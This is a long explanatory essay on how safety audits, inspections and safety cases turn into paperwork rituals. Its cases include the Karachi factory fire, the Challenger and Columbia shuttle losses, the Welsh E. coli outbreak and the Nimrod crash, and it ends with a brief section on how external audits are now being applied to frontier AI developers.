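# Compliance theater: how safety oversight becomes a ritual, and how to tell

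## What does it mean for safety oversight to become a ritual?

Safety oversight means checking whether the people who run a dangerous activity have its dangers under control. Inspectors do it in slaughterhouses, auditors in factories and review boards in space agencies, and outsiders are starting to do it at companies that build artificial intelligence. Oversight becomes a ritual when the checkers still visit, ask questions and sign the form, but they would have signed whatever the facts were, or what they write doesn't change anyone's decisions. Critics call this compliance theater. A more neutral name is ceremonial oversight, and its opposite is living oversight.

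In the summer of 2012, two inspectors visited Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, and the factory received a certificate under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions. The certificate covered nine areas, including health and safety, according to Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*. The Italian company RINA issued it three weeks before a fire at the factory killed more than 250 workers on September 11, as Zaheer (2012) reported in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*. Many of the dead were behind locked exit doors. RINA said in a response published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that the factory met the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions had changed since.

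### How people get used to danger

Outside checks exist largely because the people closest to a hazard are badly placed to notice it growing. They can gradually come to accept warning signs as normal because nothing has gone badly wrong yet. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The O-rings, rubber seals that were meant to keep hot gas inside the booster rockets, had failed. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls that she expected to find misconduct by managers who broke rules to keep to a schedule. In the archives, she found that NASA had a clear decision procedure and consistently followed it.

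Vaughan's *System Effects*, a later chapter that compares Challenger with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, describes how engineers gradually came to accept damage as normal. O-rings came back damaged from some flights. Engineers studied the damage, made a fix, concluded that they understood the problem and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The next shuttle returned safely, which seemed to confirm the judgment, and the judgment became a precedent for later ones. The warnings were never clear, because a flight with damage might be followed by one without, or the damage might arise in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually some damage occurred so often that engineers saw it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Much the same happened with the insulating foam that broke off Columbia's fuel tank.

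Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes Vaughan's argument that, in the years before the Challenger disaster, engineers and managers together arrived at a view of the booster seals that let them carry on. Most retellings focus on the hours before the launch, when engineers at the boosters' manufacturer warned against launching in the cold and their managers overruled them. Mild terms can make it easier to accept a risk. Hugh Pennington, a microbiologist who chaired a British inquiry into food poisoning, notes in *Normalisation of Deviance* that escalator fires on the London Underground were officially classed as "smoulderings" before the fatal fire at King's Cross station.

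Hiring new people does not fix this. Vaughan describes newcomers who notice that something is wrong, hear the reasoning behind it, learn that this is how things are done, and go along with it. So organizations, and the governments that regulate them, turn to people who took no part in the earlier decisions and have no deadline to meet.

Before each launch, NASA put the engineers' risk assessments through a formal, deliberately adversarial four-tier Flight Readiness Review. The review did not halt flights over the O-rings or the foam, because the reviewers relied on the project teams for their data and analysis and came to accept the damage in the same way the engineers had. In Vaughan's account, the review "ratified" the pattern it might have reversed. NASA's internal safety office depended on the organization it monitored for money and authority, and could not run its own tests. An external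 safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently.

### The instruments

A *checklist* is a list of steps or items that someone confirms one by one, often just before an act that is hard to undo, such as a takeoff or a surgical incision. An *inspection* is a visit, announced or not, to look at the thing itself. An *audit* is broader and relies more on records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of whether an organization complies with a preset standard. An organization's own staff can do an internal audit, whose results outsiders rarely see, while a third party does an external audit.

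*Certification* often follows an audit or inspection. A recognized body declares in writing that a factory, product or person meets a standard, and others rely on that declaration without checking for themselves. Under *delegated certification*, a regulator lets a manufacturer's own employees make official findings of compliance, as in the American aircraft industry. A *review board*, such as the Flight Readiness Review, meets to judge whether a project should go ahead. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft took nearly four years to write and missed the key dangers.

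All of these end in a verdict that somebody else relies on, but they differ in how close the checker gets to the hazard. An inspector can push on a fire door, while someone who certifies a factory from its policies, procedures and documentation may learn only that the factory has a rule about fire doors. The accounting scholar Michael Power has argued that auditing in general tends to move toward this second kind of check.

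### Two tests

Safety oversight is more than a ritual if its verdict depends on the facts and changes what people do. Testing this means asking what would have happened if the facts or the verdict had been different. For a factory inspection, we would ask whether the inspectors would have refused the certificate if the exits had been locked on the day of the visit, and whether the factory's customers would have stopped buying without the certificate.

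The safety researchers Rae and Alexander (2017) describe a problem with the first test in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*. They use "probative blindness" to mean safety activities that provide unwarranted assurance ("probative" means having value as proof). They find it in past accidents and in everyday safety work, where no accident has yet drawn attention to it.

The Karachi audits plainly passed the second test, because their verdicts led to real purchases. In KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014), the German retailer that was the factory's main customer says that an independent third party audited the factory four times, until no fire safety findings remained, and that KiK placed its orders in good faith. It is harder to say whether the audits failed the first test, because that depends on the state of the exits during the visits. If the exits were already unsafe,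 the inspectors missed the danger that mattered most. RINA says the factory complied. If RINA is right, the certificate was accurate in the summer but inaccurate by September 11, because it stayed in force while the facts changed. A buyer who looked at it that morning would then have seen the same document whether the doors were open or locked.

In 2020 a Karachi court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. The convictions do not settle the question of the audits, because fire precautions are meant to get people out however a fire starts. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* makes the more serious charge that once the factory had its certificate, neither the owners nor KiK had an incentive to improve its safety. If so, the certificate did some harm by removing a reason to look further.

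Meat inspection in South Wales shows a check failing only the second test. In 1994 an independent inspector made an unannounced visit to an abattoir and scored its hygiene at 11 out of 100, on a scale where anything under 66 was unacceptable. Pennington calls it the worst score ever recorded in Britain. The score reflected the facts, but the Secretary of State for Wales declined a recommendation to revoke the abattoir's licence, according to News Sniffer's *'Light touch' at E.coli abattoir*, an archived BBC report. Officials kept recording deficiencies that nobody fixed. The same inspector returned in April 2005 and found problems very similar to those from 1994. That September, contaminated meat from the abattoir, sold to a local butcher, caused an outbreak of E. coli O157 with 157 cases, most of them schoolchildren, and killed a five-year-old boy.

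*Why safety audits fail*, an article in the trade magazine HSM, describes a smaller American case. Federal auditors had proposed that New Jersey Transit provide emergency tools and working fire extinguishers on its trains. The equipment was still missing when one of the trains crashed in September 2016, killing one person and injuring 114. The article does not establish that extinguishers would have saved anyone, but the auditors had found a real gap without getting it fixed.

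Applying the tests to an organization as a whole would be a mistake, because its oversight can be real for some dangers and ceremonial for others. Vaughan points out that NASA always stopped flights to correct problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. In the same years, it kept flying with O-ring and foam damage, which was ambiguous and which the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

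A run of approvals can come from real oversight or from ritual. A factory that passes ten audits may be safe, or it may have auditors who would pass anything, and the certificates would look the same in both cases. This makes ritual hard to detect before an accident, so outsiders look for signs that a checker has real authority, such as a record of having stopped something.

### Fraud, capture and incompetence

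The South Wales outbreak involved several different failures, so it helps separate ritual from the things people confuse with it. One was fraud, which is a knowing lie. William Tudor, the butcher, had a written hazard plan that claimed quality awards the business did not have and said it cooled meat at physically impossible speeds. The Independent's *One butcher to blame for fatal E.coli outbreak* reported Pennington's conclusion that Tudor's dishonesty made the local inspectors less effective. The inspectors also missed clues about how Tudor managed food safety. That was incompetence, a failure of skill or attention, and better inspectors might have caught him with the same forms and visits. The Meat Hygiene Service had a different problem, because it knew about the abattoir's failures and allowed it to keep operating.

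Regulatory capture means that a checker has come to serve those it checks, and money is an obvious cause. Social Accountability International, the nonprofit on whose behalf the Karachi inspectors worked, got much of its financing from corporations, Pakistan Today reported, and Clean Clothes Campaign argues that auditors profit from companies' need to show that they are doing "something". Such ties probably make ritual more likely, but capture is different from ritual, since a captured checker may know the facts and deliberately withhold them. An independent checker can also fall into ritual. NASA's external safety panel was independent but did not stop the slide towards either accident. Safety personnel visited seldom and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already defined it as serious.

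The clearest mark of ritual is that people can perform it in good faith. NASA's staff, in Vaughan's account, respected hierarchy, rules and protocol, and were convinced that by following all the rules they had done everything possible for the safety of the mission. Their diligence helped reassure them. An older sociological theory suggests that this is common. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organizations adopt formal structures because society expects them, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. When the structures fit the daily work badly, organizations cope by decoupling, which means letting a gap open between the formal rules and what people do. They rely on "a logic of confidence and good faith" instead of inspection. Close checking would expose the gap, so inspection itself becomes ceremonial, according to the summary of the theory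 in AcaWiki's *Institutionalized organizations*.

The remedies therefore differ. After Challenger, the managers responsible for the flawed decisions moved to other posts or retired early. NASA wrote new procedures for tracking anomalies and let engineers take part in every level of the Flight Readiness Review. A presidential commission had also asked for a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up the office without that authority, and the safety offices at its centers were still funded by the activities they oversaw. Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost Columbia, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had again failed to speak up. Vaughan makes the fair point that hindsight hides any accidents the reforms prevented. Still, new managers and better paperwork address bad decisions and poor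 records, and they do much less when honest people carry out checks that can only come out one way.

### The same instruments in AI

Governments and companies are now applying several of these instruments to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set capability thresholds and had an internal review board, the Safety Advisory Group, recommend safeguards that the company's leadership could approve or reject. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveys the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act adds a form of certification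 for high-risk AI systems.

On September 30, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls, a form of self-regulation, as Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. By early December, leading developers had agreed to hire outside safety auditors before the end of the year, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The auditors will need methods that can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, but AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* If an auditor has no test that would reveal a given danger, the verdict on that danger will be the same whether or not the danger exists.

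## Why do audits turn into checks of paperwork?

A garment factory might have 400 workers and six fire exits, two of which supervisors sometimes lock in the afternoon to prevent theft. A retailer abroad wants to know whether the workers could get out in a fire, so it sends an auditor for two days. The auditor can test all six doors, but this shows only whether they open during the visit. For the rest of the year, the auditor has to rely on the factory's records, such as a fire policy, a training register and a log in which someone initials each door every morning. Reading these records takes up all but an hour of the visit.

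The checking in this invented case could drift towards paperwork without anyone being lazy or corrupt. Sociologists, accounting scholars and economists have all tried to explain why this happens, and they disagree about what causes the drift and what would reverse it.

### From the fire door to the door log

The best-known explanation comes from Michael Power of the London School of Economics. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999; first published in 1997) traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control, and argues that these demands fit poorly with what auditors can do. British governments of the 1980s handed public services to separate bodies but still wanted central control, and audits seemed to let them have both. The retailer is in a similar position because it no longer sews its own clothes but still has to answer for how others sew them.

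Since the auditor cannot watch the doors all year, the audit examines how the factory checks them. *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007), a critique of a 1994 essay by Power, quotes Power's description of this "systems audit", in which the auditor examines the organization's own system for monitoring itself "rather than the real time practices of the auditee". In the factory, the auditor looks for a procedure for checking that the doors open, and some evidence that people follow it, instead of testing the doors. A decent argument for this is that a working procedure protects people on the days when nobody visits. But most of the evidence that the procedure works comes from documents that the factory itself produced.

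The factory then learns what auditors look for and organizes itself to provide it. It hires a compliance manager and adds columns to the log. In *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture*, the anthropologists Shore and Wright (2026) describe how British schools, universities and charities prepared for outside inspectors by creating paper trails, records and minutes. They recall that the things auditors measured drew them away from teaching, research and caring for students.

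Power sees two ways this can end. In *decoupling*, the compliance manager uses the binders to deal with the audit while the sewing floor carries on as before, locked doors included. In *colonization*, people start to organize the work itself around the audit's categories. Supervisors come to think of fire safety as keeping the log, and they stop doing things the log has no column for, such as checking whether bales of cloth are blocking the stairs. Shore and Wright's complaint is about colonization. It is arguably worse for the workers because it uses up attention that was protecting them, whereas decoupling wastes the compliance manager's time.

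Accountants have long written about an "expectations gap" between what the public thinks an audit will uncover and what auditors agree to look for. Power's unusual claim, as Maltby explains it, is that this gap is useful to auditors, who can charge fees that match the high expectations, and to regulators, who can point to a high level of assurance. Outsiders seldom learn whether a given audit succeeded or failed, so when something goes wrong they tend to ask for more audits.

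### Why people come to like the log

This explains why the retailer and the auditor settle for paperwork, but it does less to explain why people inside the factory go along with a log they know to be crude. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) looks for the answer in the audit trail, the chain of records that lets someone trace a figure in a report back to the event behind it.

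An audit trail starts with what Power calls "primary traces", small standardized records such as the initials in the door log. Someone then combines these into an account of performance. The factory reports that it completed 99% of its door checks this quarter, and the retailer may use the figure to rank its suppliers. Power adds that making traces day after day changes the people who make them, and he divides this change into three stages.

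At first the supervisors fill in the log because they have to. They know that initialing it doesn't ensure a door is open, and they say so. Some of them initial a whole week at once. Later the log becomes routine and takes up more of their time. Complaining about it is tiring and may hurt their careers, so they start suggesting improvements to the form instead. By the third stage, people in the factory use "fire safety" to mean the log's completion rate. Staff keep the log without being pressed and devise similar ones for ladders and chemicals.

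Power attributes the movement to two forces. "Push" is people's resistance to a record that leaves out most of what they do, and "pull" is the attraction of seeing their work confirmed in a form that others accept as fact. He asks academic readers to consider how they feel about their citation counts. His main illustration is a university researcher who thinks it absurd to score the "impact" of research. Her dean talks her into writing a case study based partly on a grateful email from a company's chief executive. The case study gets the top score, the dean congratulates her, and she ends up asking for such emails and advising colleagues on their impact.

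The pull toward checking paperwork varies. People resist a record less when it fits work they already do. Power's example is the pilot's checklist before takeoff. Ticking an item is both a control action and a record of it, and pilots normally design the list themselves. The factory could imitate this by printing a code on the outside of each door, changing it daily, and having the supervisor copy it into the log. The supervisor would have to open the door to copy the code honestly.

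Fear of blame speeds up the shift to checking paperwork. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required companies to report on their internal financial controls. Companies and their advisers documented those controls in far more detail than the law required. Specialists whose standing depends on the records also spread this habit of over-documenting when they change employers.

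Power does not think all of this is bad. A goal such as fire safety may play no part in a factory's decisions until somebody counts something, and without the log, perhaps nobody would be responsible for the doors. He weighs the distortions against that benefit. The model is only a theory. Power calls the researcher's story "stylized but not entirely fictional", and he does not measure how quickly any real organization passes from one stage to the next.

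### Looking responsible

Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy, an explanation based on what a factory needs from outsiders rather than on what an auditor can see. Their examples in *Institutionalized Organizations* include safety departments, rules and programs. An organization without these looks negligent, and a no-smoking sign helps protect a company from that charge whether or not anyone enforces it. Accountants even value a safety department at what such departments cost elsewhere, regardless of what it contributes to the organization.

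Meyer and Rowan expect some organizations to rely on ceremony more than others. Customers can inspect a car and reject it, but no one can do that with a high school graduate, so schools depend more on having the proper forms and credentials. Safety looks more like schooling than like car-making. A safety department is supposed to prevent deaths in fires, but in most years even a factory with locked exits has no fire. The buyer therefore has little to go on except whether the factory has the right departments and documents. Imitation reinforces these expectations. According to Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, they become more deeply established as more organizations conform to them.

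In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell split decoupling into two kinds. In *policy-practice decoupling*, people do not do what the rules require, as when a factory's register lists monthly fire drills that never took place. In *means-ends decoupling*, people follow the rules, but what they do has little to do with the rules' purpose. The factory might hold its drill every month at ten in the morning, with the exits propped open and the supervisors warned. Its register would be accurate, but no one would have tested whether the workers could escape on an ordinary afternoon. Bromley and Powell argue, as Power summarizes them, that this second kind is becoming more common, especially where goals are vague and the link between an activity and its goal is uncertain.

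The two problems need different checks. An inspector who arrived unannounced on drill day would expose the false register but find nothing wrong with the accurate one. To discover the problem behind the accurate register, someone would have to time an evacuation that could fail.

Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to avoid close inspection, but Power thinks the opposite often happens. He cites research by Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland on American law schools, whose deans resented the published rankings but focused more and more on the job-placement figures used in them.

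### Rules without purposes, plans without experience

A supervisor who keeps a perfect log but never thinks about fire is an example of what sociologists call "ritualism". Robert Merton used the word in his 1938 essay *Social Structure and Anomie* for the habit of holding on to the approved means after giving up on the goal. John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite applied the idea to nursing homes in *Regulating Aged Care* (2007). They found ritualism among inspectors as well as staff, and traced part of it to the way regulators write standards.

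In the late 1980s Australia began to judge its nursing homes by 31 broad standards, covering matters such as privacy, dignity and a homelike environment. American inspectors worked with several hundred detailed ones. Researchers found that the Australian ratings were more consistent, even though broad standards leave more to opinion. Their explanation is that nobody can properly check hundreds of items in one visit, so each inspector concentrates on some of them, and different inspectors choose different ones. A broad standard forces inspectors to talk to residents and staff, and to each other, about whether the home is achieving the standard's purpose.

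For the factory, this suggests replacing most of a 200-line list of sign heights and door widths with the question of whether everyone on the top floor could get out within three minutes. American and Australian regulation also differed in other ways, including how readily nursing homes fought inspectors in court, and two inspectors who agree can both be wrong. Still, the comparison is evidence against the common reaction to a failed inspection, which is to add more lines to the form.

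Some safety documents have almost no practice to be compared with. Lee Clarke, in *Mission Improbable* (1999), called these "fantasy documents". He studied plans for cleaning up an enormous oil spill, evacuating the area around a nuclear power station and recovering from a nuclear war. The planners had little or no experience of such events, so they reasoned from smaller, more familiar ones. The plans persuaded audiences that somebody was in control, and many of the planners may have believed what they wrote. The factory's evacuation plan would be a fantasy document if someone had calculated the three minutes from a floor plan, assuming six open exits and no smoke. An auditor can confirm that the plan exists, is up to date and was signed by a manager, but a plan that could not work could pass the same checks.

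### A model in which everyone calculates

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, reach a similar result without appealing to habit or belief. They model a company that sells an AI system (the vendor) and an organization that builds the system into its work (the deployer). The factory and the retailer can stand in for the vendor and the deployer. They represent the regulator as a set of fixed penalties and audit powers.

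The vendor moves first and chooses two things. *Auditability*, t, measures how easily others can verify what the vendor does, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the factory, it would cover the state of the logs and the access auditors get. *Mitigation*, e, is what the vendor does to reduce the danger, such as replacing the locks with alarmed doors. The deployer sees both and buys only if t reaches a required minimum, which works like a certificate. After buying, the deployer chooses m, how closely to monitor the vendor.

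Harm then occurs with probability q = θ − e, where θ is the risk before any mitigation. Usable evidence appears with probability p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm), so both auditability and monitoring make evidence more likely, with diminishing returns. Once the deployer has bought, the vendor's payoff is

B − cost(t) − cost(e) − λF · q · (p + Δ)

Here B is the value of the sale, λF is the size of the penalty, and Δ is the extra exposure that comes from independent audits outside the vendor's control. Each cost rises with the square of the effort. The deployer's payoff is

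V − I − cost(m) − κ · q · (1 − p · δ/(1 + s))

V is what the system is worth to the deployer, I is the cost of installing it, κ is what harm would cost the deployer, and δ is the share of that loss it could recover with evidence. The switching cost, s, reduces this share. A retailer that cannot easily find another supplier gains little from proof that its current one is dangerous, so it spends less on looking for that proof.

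The vendor foresees all this. Auditability beyond the minimum costs money, makes penalties more likely and wins no additional sale, so the vendor stops exactly at the minimum. Its mitigation is

e = (λF/k) · (H + Δ)

up to the point where no risk remains. Here k measures how expensive mitigation is. H is the chance of ordinary detection plus a small bonus, because a safer vendor attracts less monitoring. Burnat and Davidson define *proxy compliance* as the outcome in which the vendor sits at the minimum for auditability and mitigates less than would be best for society.

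In the numerical example, the initial risk is 0.6, the required auditability is 0.2, and the other costs and sensitivities are all 1. Removing the whole risk is best for society.

| Setting | Switching cost (s) | Independent audit exposure (Δ) | Mitigation (e) | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
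| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

Auditability is 0.2 in every row, so someone who looked only at visible compliance could not tell a dangerous vendor from a safe one. Paperwork still helps in the model, because the required minimum would produce enough evidence to lead to mitigation of 0.18 even if the deployer did no monitoring.

In this example, audits alone would eliminate the harm, although the last row combines them with the other reform. An audit exposure of about 0.42 would be enough at any switching cost, and the row assumes 1. More generally, the vendor becomes fully accountable when Δ reaches k·e/(λF) − H, with e set at the level that is best for society. Independent audits have to supply whatever pressure ordinary detection does not. Δ is an index of exposure to penalties, so 0.42 does not mean a 42% chance of an inspection.

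Burnat and Davidson consider two other sources of pressure. Mandatory incident reports help to the extent that they reach the regulator in a usable form. Liability for harm itself works even when the vendor controls all the evidence about its conduct, because harm such as a fire is hard to hide.

The model covers a single vendor in a single period, and its numbers are illustrative. A more basic limit is that Δ is set outside the model. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that a ceremonial or captured audit would add little to Δ, so they show how much independent checking would be enough but not how to get it. Power, like Meyer and Rowan, describes the pressures that would shrink Δ.

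### The case against Power

Power's thesis became popular well beyond accounting, but accounting scholars were among its critics. In *Debating the ‘Power’ of Audit*, Humphrey and Owen (2000) disputed his explanation for the growth of auditing, his definition of an audit, and how he related audits to performance measurement. They also saw more room than he did for auditing to play a positive role.

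Maltby pressed the point about definitions much harder. Power listed environmental, medical, forensic and many other audits, then said that what these practices "really" are matters less than how people use the idea. Maltby notes that, by this standard, a Scottish school project in which children do a "health audit" of their own snacks is further proof of the audit society. This damages the claim that auditing exploded, because a count of audits means little if it can include anything called an audit. The objection matters less for the factory, where everyone agrees on what the auditor came to do.

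Maltby's charge about evidence is more serious. Christopher Hood and colleagues studied public management in eight countries in 2004 and found that the role of audit had not grown dramatically and had even declined. They called the thesis a textbook case of "selection on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the effect and then treating them as evidence for it. A researcher who visits only factories with well-kept logs and locked doors will conclude that the two go together. Maltby offers some counterexamples. In nineteenth-century Oldham, small shareholders in the cotton mills appointed auditors from among themselves and relied on the audited accounts, which the companies published in local newspapers. In 1997 an Ernst & Young audit of a Vietnamese factory that made shoes for Nike reported lethal dangers to the workers, even though Nike had commissioned and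 paid for it.

Maltby ends by describing the whole literature as professionals' "stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". Some of it does read that way, but resentful people can be right about how an audit works. The workers behind the locked door have no professional autonomy to defend, and they have an interest in audits that work. Maltby fairly complains that Power's early essay left such people out.

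Power answered in 2000 with an essay in the *International Journal of Auditing* subtitled "Second Thoughts", and he returned to the evidence in 2003. By then he accepted that the evidence was incomplete, but he wanted researchers to concentrate on finding negative consequences, which does not answer the objection about selection. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, concedes more. He lists three weaknesses that critics had found: too much reliance on Britain, the selection of cases, and no mechanism to explain why the effects persist. He presents the audit-trail model as an answer.

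It answers the complaint about mechanism well, but it does not supply the missing comparisons between countries, or between audits that worked and audits that did not. It does set out conditions under which auditors should be only weakly drawn to the record, so researchers could at least look for cases where the theory predicts little effect.

Technology may also be changing the evidence auditors have to rely on. *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (Power, 2022) asks how the thesis should adapt now that accounting, security and surveillance are converging. A sensor on each fire door would give the auditor a record of the whole year, so the auditor would no longer need to rely on initials, although someone would still have to check that nobody had tampered with the sensors.

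### What each theory would lead an observer to expect

The theories overlap, but each implies something that a patient observer could look for in a set of real factories.

| Theory | What should be visible | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Power on the audit society | As outside demands grow, auditors spend more of their time on records and less on the floor | Demands grow and time on the floor keeps pace |
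| Power on the audit trail | Staff move from attacking the log to improving it, and add records that nobody required | After years of daily use, staff still treat the log as a nuisance and keep it to a minimum |
| Meyer and Rowan | Factories with very different hazards have similar safety departments, and managers resist close inspection | Safety departments vary with the hazards, and managers invite inspectors in |
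| Bromley and Powell on means and ends | Logs prove accurate on a surprise visit, but factories with better logs do not evacuate faster | Better logs go with faster evacuations |
| Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite | Inspectors agree less as the list of standards grows | Longer lists bring more agreement |
| Clarke | Managers never test the evacuation plan in a way that could fail | Managers run hard drills and rewrite the plan after a bad one |
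| Burnat and Davidson | Visible compliance stays at the required minimum while accidents rise with switching costs; independent access brings more spending on safety | Independent access leaves spending on safety unchanged |

Power expects paperwork to outgrow the requirements, while Burnat and Davidson expect compliance to stop at the minimum. Both could be right about the same factory, because auditability in the economic model means how easily an outsider can verify the facts, and a factory can add records without making that any easier. An observer would need to measure the amount of paperwork and its auditability separately, by counting the records and then trying to check whether a random sample of them is true without the factory's help.

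## How did a safety case pass an unsafe aircraft?

Checking a few records at random would have exposed the flaws in the safety case for the Nimrod MR2, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF). Three organizations worked on the safety case between 2001 and 2005, and none of them stopped it from passing. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod with the serial number XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

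The UK Ministry of Defence later asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister known for aviation cases, to find out how such an aircraft had passed as safe. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he called what he found "paper safety", meaning safety documents that reassure people without reducing the risk.

### A hot pipe beside the fuel

Eleven minutes after XV230 refueled from a tanker aircraft, its crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Within a minute the fire had broken through the pressure hull. The crew put on oxygen masks, sent a Mayday call and turned toward Kandahar. Radio contact ended five minutes after the first warning, and a Harrier pilot flying above them soon reported that the Nimrod had exploded. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*,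 a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) explained that the crew never had a chance, because nobody could reach the burning part of the fuselage in flight and it had no automatic fire suppression.

The fuel caught fire on the cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air between engines so that the crew could shut them down and restart them in flight. According to an article from SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, the duct ran through the bottom of a bay, close to fuel pipes. The duct could reach 400 degrees.

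In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the Review's own summary, Haddon-Cave blamed design flaws from three decades. In about 1969 the manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted the duct. In about 1979 its successor, British Aerospace, added a cooling pack. The pack drew its power from the duct, so the duct had to be in use whenever the pack was, according to an anonymous post in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. Then, in about 1989, British Aerospace fitted permanent in-flight refueling equipment, which gave fuel another way into the bay. XV230 had been the first Nimrod to enter service, in October 1969, and by the 1990s it was more dangerous than when the RAF received it.

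Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, but he could only estimate where the fuel came from. Nearby enemy forces had cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later vanished. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refueling. A leaking coupling was the next most likely source, and damage from a broken duct was a distant third.

### Through three sets of hands

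A safety case for an old aircraft should examine everything that could destroy the aircraft and show what controls each danger. Regulations made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft in September 2002, after work on the Nimrod's had begun. That work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review that Pennington quotes.

BAE Systems, formerly British Aerospace, did the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning that work on them was unfinished, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning that they had no risk rating. Some were both, including Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire at the cross-feed duct.

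At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that it had finished the task. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. Anyone at the meetings could have asked for the number, and BAE Systems would have had to reveal the gap or lie. Checking the reports would have been almost as effective. If 40% of the hazards on a long list are open, a random sample of ten has a better than 99% chance of including at least one of them.

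The customer was the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the ministry group responsible for supporting the aircraft. The Review said the team "outsourced its thinking". The team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case, and it signed off the work without reading the reports carefully.

QinetiQ, a defense technology company, acted as the independent adviser. It sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. Asking QinetiQ to name the three worst hazards would probably have revealed this. QinetiQ had also never clarified its role, and the project team had failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case. Each organization could therefore assume that another was doing the real check.

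The project team then took over the third phase and rated the outstanding hazards itself, classing H73 as "Tolerable". Such ratings combine an event's severity with its likelihood, so a fire that would destroy the aircraft can pass only if somebody judges it very unlikely. George Baber, who had led the team, told the inquest that an explosion in the bay had been graded "improbable", Army Technology reported. He also called it a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe.

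To justify "improbable", the team would have needed to know how often the fuel system leaked and how often ducts failed. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, records that nobody was monitoring trends in fuel leaks or had analyzed the history of duct failures. In November 2004, with the safety case still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

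The people who flew and repaired the Nimrod at RAF Kinloss in Scotland could have told those writing the safety case about leaks. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said they had no involvement at all in the safety case and very few of them knew it existed. The Review's summary is a little milder, criticizing the project team for failing to ensure "adequate" involvement.

BAE Systems' silence at the handover was closer to deceit than to ritual, but it worked only because the other two organizations were treating their part as a formality. The company had left H73 unrated rather than giving it a false rating, so a customer who read the entry could have asked why it had no rating.

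### "Safe anyway"

The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Vaughan found the same reasoning at NASA, where each safe return seemed to confirm that the damage was acceptable. Haddon-Cave used her phrase, the normalization of deviance, to describe how the RAF had got used to fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s.

Thirty years without a fire of this kind is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because for much of that time the aircraft was newer, had different equipment and did an easier job. The permanent refueling equipment was only about 16 years old when the team completed the safety case, and the heavy flying over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq was more recent still.

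The assumption also changed how people read the document. Someone who already believes that an aircraft is safe sees a hazard without a rating as unfinished paperwork and naturally finishes it, which is more or less what the project team did with H73.

Haddon-Cave gave great weight to the conditions in which the team worked. In July 1998 a group of RAF reviewers had warned that the Nimrod force was short of people and experience and was trying to get "a quart out of a pint pot". Their warnings were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The government's Strategic Defence Review of the same year started a long run of cuts and reorganizations. The ministry's logistics organization, which included the project team, had to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years.

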